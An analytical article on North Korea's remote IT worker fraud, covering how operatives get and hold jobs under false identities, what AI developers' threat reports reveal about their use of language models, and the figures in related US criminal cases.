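# North Korea's AI-assisted remote IT worker fraud and what it shows about AI risk assessment

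## How the fraud works, with or without AI

North Korea's remote IT worker fraud is a state-run scheme in which North Korean programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and hand most of the pay to their government. Official documents call these people "IT workers", but "operatives" is less confusing because the honest applicants they compete with are IT workers too. Operatives depend on facilitators, people outside North Korea who lend an identity, look after a laptop, attend an interview or move money. Eleven governments run the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to track breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea (officially the DPRK). The team's report *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that the scheme earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024.

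Since early 2025, AI developers (companies that build and offer language models) have reported operatives among their users. Language models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text and code on request. The same model can draft a cover letter, suggest an answer to an interviewer's question and fix a faulty program. How much these abilities changed the fraud, and whether AI developers could have foreseen the change, depends on what the fraud requires and how its organisers met those needs before language models were available.

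North Korean IT workers were running this fraud for years before OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. In September 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese technology firm, its North Korean chief executive and a Russian sister company over income from programmers who hid behind aliases and front companies, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S Hits Russian Subsidiary of Chinese Tech-Firm with N.Korea-Related Sanctions* (2018). In *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, two South Korean researchers date the forged profiles and résumés to about 2017. They attribute much of what followed to the pandemic. Companies that had never hired remote workers began to do so and, as Microsoft points out, came to rely on checking identities online and granting access remotely.

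### Why North Korea does it, and who takes part

Sanctions give North Korea a motive for the fraud and its workers a reason to hide their identities. They cut off much of the foreign currency that the country used to earn, and software work brings in dollars without any shipment that could be inspected. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution also required member states to send home, by December 2019, nearly all North Koreans earning income on their territory. Few employers could therefore lawfully hire an operative who applied under a real name and nationality.

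Much of the money supports weapons. In *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI traced most of the operatives abroad to a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which is in charge of developing and producing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry and army units also send out teams.

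The operatives are an elite by North Korean standards. Schools select them young, and three leading universities teach computing and related subjects to about 30,000 students. Abroad, an operative earns at least ten times as much as a North Korean construction or factory worker but keeps little of it. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the government receives 85–90% of the revenue. Each team has a manager who is responsible for meeting its monthly quota and makes sure that everyone has usable identity documents and payment accounts. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts the quota at $10,000 or more per person. State security officers watch some of the teams to deter defection. The 2022 guidance from American agencies also describes excessive hours, constant surveillance and instances of forced labour, so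 some of the people committing this fraud are themselves victims of a crime.

China hosts the most workers, between 1,000 and 1,500 in early 2025 by the monitoring team's count. Several hundred more work from North Korea. Living conditions can be basic. One group of fifteen lived in a clothing factory dormitory near the Chinese border city of Dandong and built gambling websites in teams of four.

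### One job from start to finish

To apply for jobs, an operative first creates a persona with a name, a work history, a portfolio of sample projects, and profiles on the networking sites where recruiters look. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a report on the operatives its security researchers track under that name, describes personas built on stolen identities, identities "rented" from willing people, and invented identities with forged papers. The operative usually claims to live in the employer's country.

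Operatives then apply for jobs in bulk. They answer advertisements, bid for projects on freelance platforms, approach recruiters directly and sign up with staffing agencies. Late in 2024 a single operative ran at least twelve personas across Europe and the United States, and used some of them to vouch for others. Applying on this scale takes considerable work, and the FBI has found teams paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to fill in as many applications as they can in a set period.

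An employer who replies will want to meet the candidate. Some operatives take the interview themselves, after rehearsing from a script that includes a reason why they must work remotely, while others send someone else. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a newcomer whom a team recruited as a "caller" for her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been through an interview, yet within days of her arrival the team had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Other operatives handled the technical work. The FBI warned employers in July 2025 that the person who passes the interview may not be the one who does the job.

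After the offer, the employer ships a laptop to a facilitator's address in the country where the persona claims to live. The facilitator keeps it switched on and online, and the operative controls it from abroad, so the employer's systems register an employee working from an ordinary home. A home or office where a facilitator keeps such machines is called a laptop farm. The farms investigators find are usually smaller than the name suggests. In June 2025, FBI agents searched 21 known or suspected farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, or six to seven per address, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*. By October 2026, the FBI was describing a move to more farms with fewer laptops at each, which limits the loss when agents find one.

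Once hired, the operative has to do the work, and many do it well. According to Microsoft, some companies counted these workers among their most talented employees. An operative may hold more than one job at once, and teams increasingly pass assignments to freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and neighbouring countries for a fraction of the salary. Most operatives must record their screens so that their superiors can check the day's work. The FBI therefore concludes that data almost always leaves the company, even if nobody meant to steal it. The main aim is to earn wages, but some operatives also steal data deliberately and threaten to publish it once they lose the job.

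Operatives need more helpers to get paid, because a salary has to go into an account that a bank has opened for someone. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, describes a typical arrangement in which a third party receives the pay, keeps part of it as a fee and sends the rest abroad. Facilitators also set up shell companies that appear to employ the operative. In one American case, prosecutors say, six facilitators earned at least $696,000 in total. Brokers then convert wages into cryptocurrency or back into cash. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* names the head of a Vietnamese company who converted about $2.5 million for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, some of it operatives' earnings.

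Facilitators are involved at nearly every stage. Some know whom they are helping, while others have answered what looked like an advertisement for easy freelance work, or believe they are doing a favour for a displaced Ukrainian or a Chinese programmer who needs an American presence. Teams look for people who are short of money, and the FBI has seen them threaten violence against those who want to stop. The services facilitators offer have grown to include appearing on camera and supplying fingerprints or a urine sample for an employer's checks.

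### The campaigns that pose as employers

North Korea also runs campaigns in which the attacker poses as a recruiter and targets programmers looking for work. The best known is Contagious Interview, the subject of Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026). A recruiter from a supposed cryptocurrency or AI firm contacts a candidate, holds a technical conversation and sets a routine-looking exercise. The exercise contains malicious code, which the candidate runs. The attackers aim to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, not to get hired and draw a salary.

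The fake recruiters' campaign and the employment fraud are easy to confuse, since both involve North Koreans, programmers and dishonest interviews, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks described them side by side in November 2023. They also overlap. ESET (2025), another security firm, considers the fake recruiters and the operatives "tightly bound", and Zscaler found that personal data taken from job seekers is used to create new false identities for the employment fraud. Operatives have also stolen cryptocurrency from companies that hired them. But a language model helps the recruiters by writing malicious code for fake coding tests, and helps the fraud by doing an employee's routine programming tasks, so we can infer very little about the second kind of help from evidence of the first.

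### What each step requires

Broken down by what it demands, the job looks like this:

| Step | Language | Programming skill | Face and voice | Physical address or legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the persona | Work history, profiles | Sample projects | Photograph | Often a real person's documents |
| Applying | Letters, forms, messages | Little | None | None beyond the persona's |
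| Interview | Live conversation | Technical questions | Usually both | Sometimes an identity check |
| Receiving the laptop | Little | None | None | A home or office in the right country |
| Doing the work | Daily messages, meetings | The job itself | At some meetings | The laptop stays where it is |
| Collecting the pay | Little | None | Sometimes, for a bank | An account in someone's name |

Most of the steps require language skills, which have long been a weak point for the operatives. In 2022 the American agencies noted that operatives preferred text chat to video calls. The governments behind the 2026 alert still list clumsy, machine-translated phrasing as a warning sign, although they add that a language model can now remove it. Programming is the one skill the state trains its operatives in, but their ability varies, and a team that holds many jobs needs more hours of programming than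 its members can supply.

Facilitators earn their fees from the work in the other two columns. A different kind of AI from a language model can alter a photograph or a voice, but it is still possible to hire a person to appear on camera. An address is even harder to replace with software, because someone has to sign for the parcel and the bank account has to be in someone's name.

### The terms of AI risk assessment

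Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests it and analyses what harm people might do with it. This pre-release assessment can find only the kinds of harm the assessors thought to look for, so choosing what to test matters as much as the tests.

The choice depends on a threat model, which is a stated account of who might do harm with a system, by what steps and with what result. For this fraud, the actor would be a North Korean team and the steps would be the ones in the table. The result would be money for a weapons programme and a stranger with access to a company's systems.

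Assessors then ask about uplift, which is how much more harm the actor can do with a language model than with the best alternative. For an operative, that alternative is often a freelancer. A team whose English or programming isn't good enough can already pay one to write the applications, take the interview or do the assignments, so the uplift is whatever a model adds beyond that, perhaps by lowering costs, speeding up the work or letting one team hold more jobs.

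A usage policy is an AI developer's list of what users may not do with its models. The developer enforces it mainly after release, by finding and closing accounts that break the rules. Operatives need accounts to use the models, like anyone else, and the FBI included help with buying access to AI models in its list of services that American facilitators provide.

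## What AI developers saw in their own accounts

AI developers can read what people typed into their models, so they can see parts of the employment fraud that nobody else can. An employer sees only the persona, but a developer that finds the right account can see the same person ask for a cover letter, then help with an interview question, then an explanation of the code they are supposed to be fixing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published evidence of this kind in 2025, and its focus shifted over time from mostly looking for work to mostly doing it.

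### Looking for work

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes what government-backed hackers had been asking Gemini. Google's threat analysts matched hacking groups they were already tracking to Gemini accounts and read their prompts. The nine groups backed by North Korea wanted help with malicious scripts, background on the South Korean and American militaries, and information about cryptocurrency, all of which one would expect of state hackers.

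One group also had Gemini write cover letters from job postings and draft proposals for freelance work. Its members looked up average salaries for specific jobs and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google thought this was "likely" part of the effort to place operatives in foreign companies, but acknowledged that many of the questions would be common for anyone applying for work. Its suspicion came from knowing who was asking, since the cover letters themselves had nothing wrong with them.

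The analysts also looked beyond Gemini and found that operatives held accounts with two writing assistants, which Google thought might make up for weak English. One suspected operative's profile photo resembled several pictures on the internet, which suggested that someone had made it with editing software. Operatives also had accounts at a company that hires people to train AI models, so some may have seen the AI industry as another source of wages.

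Google concluded that, in general, language models let state hackers work faster and in greater volume but did not give them new abilities. That is fairly reassuring about hacking, but less so about a fraud that consists largely of job applications and routine programming, where greater volume can mean more salaries.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) follows the hiring process much further. OpenAI had banned dozens of accounts whose users were writing résumés, online profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants, often tailoring them to a specific job listing. The users then invented other people to provide references for the applicants and recommend them for openings, much as the operative with twelve personas had done in late 2024.

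The users appear to have used the model to answer technical and behavioral questions in job interviews. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools, so as far as the company could tell, the model supplied text and a person still had to say it convincingly to the interviewer.

The users also had the model write social media posts to attract facilitators, including people who would keep a laptop at home or lend their identity for a background check. OpenAI traced some of the material it had seen to LinkedIn. One post seemed aimed at Americans who would not know what they were supporting. A language model can therefore be of some use even in the parts of the fraud that seemed to depend entirely on people, because it can help operatives find and persuade facilitators.

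Once they appeared to have jobs, the same users asked for help with writing code, troubleshooting and messaging their coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, kept irregular hours or had logged in from a country where they were not supposed to be. These were the most suspicious of the requests OpenAI described, since most employees do not need to invent a reason for where they are.

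### Core operators and contractors

OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), published in June, described work that looked more organised. In the earlier accounts, people had used the model to produce personas one at a time. Now some users were trying to generate résumés automatically by combining job descriptions with skill templates and stored persona profiles. They also asked about building software to track their job applications. OpenAI described "some degree" of automation but did not claim that the system worked well.

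OpenAI thought the accounts belonged to two types of user. Those it called core operators ran the automated résumé writing, researched ways to work remotely on company laptops and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors in different parts of the world. They also drafted text about finding people in the United States to receive the laptops. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete the application tasks they had been given. Some of their chats contained drafts of what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about payment and the personas they were meant to use.

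Some indicators pointed to contractors in Africa posing as job applicants, which fits the FBI's later finding that teams pay freelancers in West Africa to fill in applications. This makes the chat records harder to interpret, because the person asking ChatGPT for help with an application may be an operative or a freelancer who has never met one. Poor English or naive questions may therefore reflect only the freelancer's abilities, not those of the North Korean who will do the job.

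OpenAI saw the same campaigns use both automated résumés and hired contractors, who themselves used ChatGPT. This also bears on uplift, because automation may have reduced the number of people a team had to pay, but in mid-2025 it had not removed the need for them.

### Doing the job

The best evidence about the operatives' daily work comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Anthropic had banned what it called a large number of operatives' accounts, and it sorted their use of Claude into four categories. "Frontend" work is on the part of a website or application that a visitor sees and clicks on, and "backend" work is on the servers and databases behind it.

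| Type of use | Share of activity | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building pages and their components |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | General programming tasks, often in the language Python |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching, practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server-side programs and the connections between systems |

Ninety percent of the activity was therefore some kind of programming. Anthropic separately estimated that about 80% of the use was consistent with active employment, meaning it looked like the work of someone who already had a job. On these figures, operatives used Claude mainly to do the jobs they had obtained under their personas, and only occasionally to build the personas.

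The two figures do not quite match. If both measure the same activity, roughly a tenth of it was programming that Anthropic did not connect with a job. Sample projects for a portfolio would fall there, as would the coding tests that employers set for applicants, which Anthropic says operatives took with Claude's help. The table also has no row for résumés, cover letters or messages to colleagues, although Anthropic describes all of them at length. Either they made up very little of the total or they were counted in another category. Anthropic does not say whether the percentages refer to conversations, messages or volume of text, how many accounts they cover, or over what period. The table is good evidence that programming dominated, but it is not a sound basis for distinguishing between, say, 26% and 30%.

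"Consistent with" is a cautious phrase too. Someone building a settings page for an employer sends much the same requests as someone building one for a freelance client or to show at an interview. Anthropic presumably had context that helped it tell these apart, such as pasted messages from managers, but it does not describe how it arrived at the 80%.

The table measures how the operatives spent their time with Claude, and the uses that took up more of that time did not necessarily help them more. An interview takes an hour and the job may last a year, so programming would dominate the records even if Claude's most valuable contribution was getting an operative through the interview. To know which help mattered most, we would need to know which jobs the operatives would have failed to get or keep without it.

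### Requests that look harmless

Most of the help that the three companies describe is help they also sell to millions of honest customers. Anthropic illustrated its findings with simulated versions of real prompts. In one, a user pastes the code for a settings page and asks what it does. In others, the user asks how to set up a project, answer a client who is recruiting programmers, or describe a difficult situation in an interview. A model that refused such requests would be useless to programmers and job seekers, who make up a good part of its users.

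Google reported that Gemini declined to write malware for state hackers who asked for it outright, but helped with ordinary tasks such as creating content and simple coding. Unlike a request for malware, which gives some evidence of its purpose, a request to repair a web form gives almost none. The harm in this fraud comes from who is paid for the work and where the money goes afterwards.

Some requests are deceptive on their face, such as one for a reference from a person the user makes clear is invented, or one for a post recruiting strangers to host laptops for a "colleague" who cannot receive them. But even a cover story for avoiding video calls could come from an employee who doesn't want colleagues to see their home. OpenAI was persuaded by the combination of requests. Its users were producing résumés for several different people, references from several more, advertisements for laptop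 hosts and excuses for logging in from abroad, and very few honest workers would need all of these.

Evidence of the fraud comes from an account or a cluster of accounts, and seldom from a single request. This makes it hard for the model itself to stop the fraud, because it normally deals with one conversation at a time. If an operative asks about résumés on Monday and about a broken web page on Thursday, neither conversation looks suspicious on its own.

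### Whether the operatives could program without Claude

Anthropic drew a much stronger conclusion from its records than Google or OpenAI had drawn from theirs. It inferred that the operatives could not do their jobs themselves, because they did not appear able to write code, debug it or communicate professionally without Claude's help. Yet they were passing interviews and satisfying employers. Anthropic argued that North Korea could previously send out only as many operatives as its elite universities could train, and that language models had removed that limit. If this is right, the fraud can grow far beyond the supply of good programmers, which would make AI's contribution very large.

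The inference is based on what the users asked. Several of the simulated prompts are very basic for a working programmer. One user asks how to check whether a programming language is installed, another asks how to use Outlook, and a third pastes the address of a database and asks what it means. Other prompts suggest unfamiliarity with life abroad. One user asks what a smiling emoticon means, and another needs an explanation of a colleague's remark about the season's first picnic. Anthropic also reports that operatives needed step-by-step guidance to build simple parts of web pages and used Claude for routine debugging.

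This is evidence that some users were weak programmers, or at least weak in the tools their jobs required, but it does not show that they could not program. People ask language models for things they could do themselves because it is quicker, and an experienced programmer who has just inherited someone else's project will ask what an unfamiliar line means. One of Anthropic's examples is a question about setting up a message-handling system on a cluster of servers, which a competent programmer might well ask. The picnic and emoticon examples show trouble with English and culture, which operatives had long before language models, including those who could code.

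Anthropic could see only the tasks that operatives brought to Claude, not the ones they finished alone, and more reading would not correct for that selection. A programmer who did nine tasks alone and asked for help with the tenth would look to Anthropic like someone who always asks. The published prompts are also simulated and chosen as illustrations, so a reader cannot tell whether the most basic questions were common or just memorable.

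Anthropic writes in its report's summary that operatives "appear unable" to perform basic technical tasks. By the end, it writes that they "cannot" build simple components without guidance, and nothing in between explains the firmer wording.

Anthropic writes that these operatives were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, and adds in brackets that this is "according to public reporting". Operatives have certainly worked at such companies. But the surprising part of Anthropic's conclusion is that people who cannot code hold these jobs, which requires the users who asked basic questions to be the same people as the employees at the large firms. Anthropic saw the users in its chat records but relies on press reports for the employees, and it does not show that the two groups overlap.

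If the operatives depended on Claude, those whose accounts Anthropic banned should have lost their jobs, or at least struggled at work for a time. Anthropic cannot observe whether this happened, or whether a banned user opened another account, switched to a competitor's model, paid a freelancer or managed without help. Microsoft's report that some employers ranked these workers among their most talented does not settle whether they were skilled, because a good language model might make an unskilled worker look talented. Resolving the dispute over the operatives' skill requires evidence from outside the accounts.

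### How sure each company was about its users

The companies also differ in how confidently they say that the people in the accounts were North Korean.

| Company | Whom it identified | Grounds | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025 | Hacking groups backed by North Korea | It was already tracking the groups | Whether the job questions served the fraud |
| OpenAI, February and June 2025 | People behaving as operatives do | Resemblance to published descriptions | Where the users were, their nationality and their success |
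| Anthropic, August 2025 | North Korean operatives | Public reports and private exchanges of intelligence | What tied each account to North Korea |

Google knew who its users were but had to guess at their purpose. OpenAI could clearly see what its users were doing, down to the laptop hosts and the excuses, but said in both of its reports that it could not determine their locations or nationalities. It said the behaviour was consistent with schemes that Microsoft, Google and others had connected to North Korea.

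Matching accounts against a published description is a sensible way to identify a known fraud. Its known weakness is that a programmer in some third country who hides their location to earn an American salary would leave similar records, as would a criminal ring that had copied the North Korean method. The matches also cannot independently confirm the description, because it was used to identify the accounts. OpenAI's reports add a great deal on how people conducting this sort of fraud use a language model, but less to the case that those people were North Korean.

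Anthropic writes about North Korean operatives without such reservations. It started with a set of accounts found through public reporting, then expanded the set with intelligence from private partners. The partners may have had excellent evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details that give an operative away. Still, outsiders must take the attribution on trust, and Anthropic's confidence depends partly on evidence from organisations it does not name.

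The reports are more convincing together than any one is alone. The three companies have different customers and different ways of finding accounts, yet they describe much the same sequence of work, which investigators had already pieced together from employers and facilitators. I am fairly confident that operatives used all three companies' models, but I have little confidence that any particular account was North Korean.

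### What the chats leave out

Chat records are most useful for showing what users asked for, in their own words and with their mistakes. They can also capture material that employers never see, such as a contractor's question about being paid. OpenAI said in June that using a model at every step had probably made the operatives more efficient, but had also let one company look across the whole operation and share what it learned.

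An AI developer sees only what users do with its model, so it can see a job application being written without knowing whether anyone replied. It learns about pay only if the user mentions it, and even then it cannot tell whether the money arrived or how much of it reached Pyongyang. Anthropic's report refers to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure comes from the FBI and covers the whole fraud, including what operatives earned without Claude's help.

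Employers' satisfaction is almost as hard to observe. A user might paste in a manager's praise or complaints, but the developer would have only one manager's opinion on one day. It would not know whether the employer kept the code, rewrote it or dismissed the programmer a month later. OpenAI said twice that judging the impact of these schemes would require information from several parties, and in February it added that it could see only a small portion of the activity. Anthropic stated that operatives deliver work their employers accept, but it could not have established this from its own records alone.

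Counting operatives is also difficult. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in the cases it described in February, and Google put the number of North Koreans in the scheme in the thousands, but dividing the first number by the second would not give the share of operatives who use ChatGPT. A single operative may open several accounts, a team can share one, and some accounts may be in the name of an American facilitator who bought the access.

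The users whom developers catch may not be typical. Someone who sends Claude hundreds of requests a week leaves investigators far more evidence than someone who sends three, and a careless user leaves more than a careful one. Both effects would make the operatives who are caught look more dependent on AI than operatives in general. The bias could also run the other way, because the heaviest users of AI might prefer models they can download and run on a private computer, where no developer keeps a record of the conversation. We do not know which bias is larger.

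Even a well-documented account may show only part of its owner's use of AI. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of malicious users appeared to work with several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated this in February and added that such users may choose different models for different stages of an operation. If an operative writes résumés with ChatGPT and code with Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic will each see only part of the work. This could partly explain why the two companies' findings differed in 2025, although neither has published figures that would allow a proper comparison.

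### Later reports

The developers kept publishing, but much of their later material on North Korea concerns hacking, which reveals little about whether an operative can hold down a job. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), from October, describes Korean-language accounts whose users wanted help with malware and with stealing passwords. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. In November, Google (2025) reported that hackers were shifting from using AI to save time towards using malware that calls on AI while it runs. The following February, Google listed North Korea among the four countries whose hackers had used AI in late 2025 for research, choosing targets and writing deceptive emails.

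Anthropic's next long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does not update the usage table. It was published in September and covers accounts that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from hacking to biology. It contains no case of remote-job fraud and attributes none of its cases to North Korea. The only case under scams and fraud is a Chinese studio that ran more than twenty dating apps and filled them with personas controlled by Claude.

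Anthropic's report is weak evidence that the operatives had stopped. Anthropic says that it selected the most notable and novel activity, and by 2026 North Koreans asking for help with web pages were no longer notable or novel. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published the following month, found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though some had adopted it much more than others.

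Two of the September cases help explain why the employment fraud is hard to see from a conversation alone. In one, the instructions for dating-app personas read like those of an ordinary companion or role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges that users paid. In the other, a buyer for Russian defence customers had Claude look up suppliers and draft requests for quotations. Anthropic says such requests are particularly hard to police because each one seems "individually mundane". The same could be said of the programming help in its 2025 table.

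The September report also suggests that the table is out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic described people who asked Claude to explain code or guide them through a task. A year later, most of the hacking operations it described relied on Claude to carry out or coordinate the work, sometimes for hours with little supervision. If operatives have changed in the same way, they may now be giving Claude whole assignments, and one person could hold more jobs than the 2025 records suggest. Anthropic has published no newer breakdown of how operatives use Claude that would let us check.

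## What the criminal cases establish

American prosecutors have the records of hiring and pay that AI developers lack. Since 2024 they have filed court papers that list employers, stolen names, laptop deliveries and wage payments down to the cent. These cases concern the same fraud as the developers' reports, but they don't prove that anyone used language models. The most detailed papers contain no allegation that anyone used AI to get or do a job, and most of the schemes began years before ChatGPT's release.

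### The main cases

Christina Chapman's case involved the most money of the cases below. Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. FBI agents searched the house in October 2023 and found more than 90 computers, with notes linking each one to a company and an American identity, according to special agent David Booth's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*. When prosecutors announced charges in May 2024, CNN (2024) reported that the scheme had used the identities of 60 Americans, affected 300 companies and earned $6.8 million. The employers included a national television network and a carmaker. The operatives also tried and failed to get into two government agencies, according to Mallin's (2024) ABC News report, *3 North Koreans infiltrated US companies in 'staggering' alleged telework fraud*.

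By the time Chapman pleaded guilty, the estimate had grown to more than $17 million, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Matthew Knoot ran a much smaller laptop farm in Nashville from July 2022 until the FBI searched his home in August 2023. Operatives used it to work for at least four companies under one stolen identity, "Andrew M." The companies paid more than $250,000 in wages and spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. Prosecutors charged Knoot in August 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that he received an 18-month sentence in May 2026.

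In December 2024 the Justice Department announced a Missouri indictment of fourteen North Koreans. An FBI official accused them of deceiving companies across the United States and stealing many Americans' identities. The local U.S. attorney thought the danger was greatest for businesses that need many contract workers quickly. The case has not gone to trial, so the accusations remain unproven.

On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced indictments in Georgia and Massachusetts. The Georgia indictment charges four North Koreans who worked together in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors allege that two of them got jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and a virtual token company in Serbia, then stole cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 from their employers in early 2022. All four were still at large when the department announced the indictment.

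The Massachusetts case led to the longest sentence of these cases. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, helped operatives work at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024 using the identities of more than 80 Americans. Kejia Wang managed at least five other facilitators and travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. The companies lost at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other costs. Both men pleaded guilty. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Eight other defendants remained at large.

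Five more people pleaded guilty in November 2025. Three young men in Georgia, one of them an active-duty soldier, admitted hosting the laptops and lending their identities to people they knew were abroad. Two of them took drug tests in the operatives' place. Erick Prince, a New Yorker, had supplied supposedly "certified" workers through his own company. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, had sold and rented out identities and accounts to remote workers, including North Koreans. The Justice Department said the schemes together affected more than 136 companies and brought in $2.2 million. That sum is almost exactly what the operatives earned through Prince and the three men, so it seems to leave out the pay of Didenko's customers.

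The newest large case is an indictment in Ohio, which the Justice Department (2026) announced on 13 October. It names two Americans, whom the authorities have arrested, and ten people in China, while the names of two more defendants are under seal. Prosecutors allege that the group placed operatives at more than 70 companies between 2019 and about July 2025, in industries from health care to manufacturing. According to Otto's (2026) CyberScoop report, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, they also allege that the group filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 identity theft victims. Much of the indictment concerns an Ohio man whom prosecutors have not charged. He allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000.

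The department announced the results of a search operation in Texas on the same day. FBI agents went to more than 40 homes in late September, and they seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices over the whole operation. That is fewer than five devices per home, compared with six or seven laptops per address in the June 2025 searches. This fits the FBI's account of a move to smaller farms. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department did not reply when asked whether the Ohio arrests and the Texas searches were connected, so the Texas devices are not evidence for the Ohio figures.

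| Case | Period | Companies | Identities | Operatives' earnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Oct 2020–Oct 2023 | More than 300 | 60 when charged | More than $17 million, including Chapman's share | Guilty plea, 102 months |
| Knoot | Jul 2022–Aug 2023 | At least 4 | 1 | More than $250,000 | 18 months |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–Oct 2024 | More than 100 | More than 80 | More than $5 million | Guilty pleas, 108 and 92 months |
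| Three Georgia men | Sep 2019–Nov 2022 | No separate figure | Their own | About $1.28 million | Guilty pleas |
| Prince and others | Apr 2018–Aug 2024, as charged | At least 64 | Stolen, lent and invented | More than $943,000 | Prince: guilty plea, 18 months |
| Didenko | From Jan 2018, as charged | 40 | About 871 on file | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Guilty plea |
| Ohio indictment | 2019–Jul 2025 | More than 70 | More than 25 | About $3 million | Allegations, two arrests |

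Some of the cases are connected. In September 2023 one of Didenko's customers grew impatient because a laptop sent to a farm in Virginia still wasn't online. The customer had Didenko forward it to Chapman, who got it running by 6 October. The FBI searched her house three weeks later. Some employers and identities may therefore appear in more than one row, so adding up the columns could count them more than once.

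### What the money figures can show

The Wangs' scheme brought in $5 million from 100 companies, or about $50,000 per company, and the Ohio figures of $3 million from 70 companies average about $43,000. In the Florida case involving Prince, an operative told him in 2021 that a new job would pay $120,000 a year. At that rate, $50,000 is five months' pay. One might infer that operatives usually lost their jobs within half a year, perhaps because they performed poorly.

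The averages cannot support that conclusion. In Chapman's case, the average is about $23,000 a company using the indictment's figures and $57,000 using the plea's, though the number of companies barely changed. In the Florida indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America vs. Jin Sung-Il*, prosecutors counted at least 64 companies that gave the group work but put a figure on payments from only ten of them, about $866,000 in all. Dividing that total by 64 gives $13,500 a company, while dividing it by ten gives almost $87,000. The indictment does not make clear whether the other 54 companies paid little, paid nothing, or paid through accounts that investigators did not trace.

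Individual jobs tell us more. The Massachusetts indictment that the Justice Department (2025) published gives the dates and wages for six of them:

| Employer | Period of payments | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, California | Jan 2023–May 2024 | $198,850 |
| Semiconductor distributor, Massachusetts | Jan–Nov 2023 | $117,643 |
| Online media company, Massachusetts | Apr–Sep 2022 | $31,365 |
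| Defence contractor, California, first persona | Jan–Apr 2024 | $33,757 |
| Same contractor, second persona | Jan–Apr 2024 | $26,278 |
| Same contractor, third persona | Jan–Apr 2024 | $17,038 |

The best-paid operative kept the job for nearly sixteen months. At the defence contractor, wages to all three personas stopped in the same week of April 2024, which suggests that the company discovered the fraud rather than that it dismissed three bad programmers. The longest job began after ChatGPT's release and one of the shorter ones ended before it, but prosecutors picked these six jobs as examples, so they can't be used to compare operatives with and without AI.

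Prosecutors also gave clean-up costs for three of the four employers, and in each case these were higher than the wages. The software company paid an operative $199,000, then incurred about $282,000 in legal fees, repairs and other losses. Revenue to North Korea is a poor measure of the damage to employers, because wages made up less than half of what these three companies lost.

### Mentions of AI in the court papers

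Booth's affidavit against Didenko and the Florida and Massachusetts indictments are the most useful documents for checking whether prosecutors attributed anything to AI, because they describe in detail how operatives got false papers, passed interviews and received their pay. The table also covers the charging document against Kejia Wang and the Justice Department's announcements of other cases.

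| Document | Mention of AI | Explanation of the false identities |
|---|---|---|
| Didenko affidavit, April 2024 | None | Rented and stolen identities, purchased forgeries, paid stand-ins |
| Announcement of arrests and website seizures, May 2024 | Advertising on operatives' fake company websites | A man lent his identity, and someone else did the interview and the work |
| Florida indictment, January 2025 | None | Operatives' photographs combined with other people's details |
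| Massachusetts indictment, June 2025 | One victim's line of business | Operatives' photographs on forged papers in stolen names |
| Charging paper against Kejia Wang, list of methods | None | The same as in the Massachusetts indictment |
| Announcement of guilty pleas, November 2025 | None | Facilitators' own, false or stolen identities |
| Announcement of the Wangs' sentences, April 2026 | The same victim's line of business | Stolen identities |
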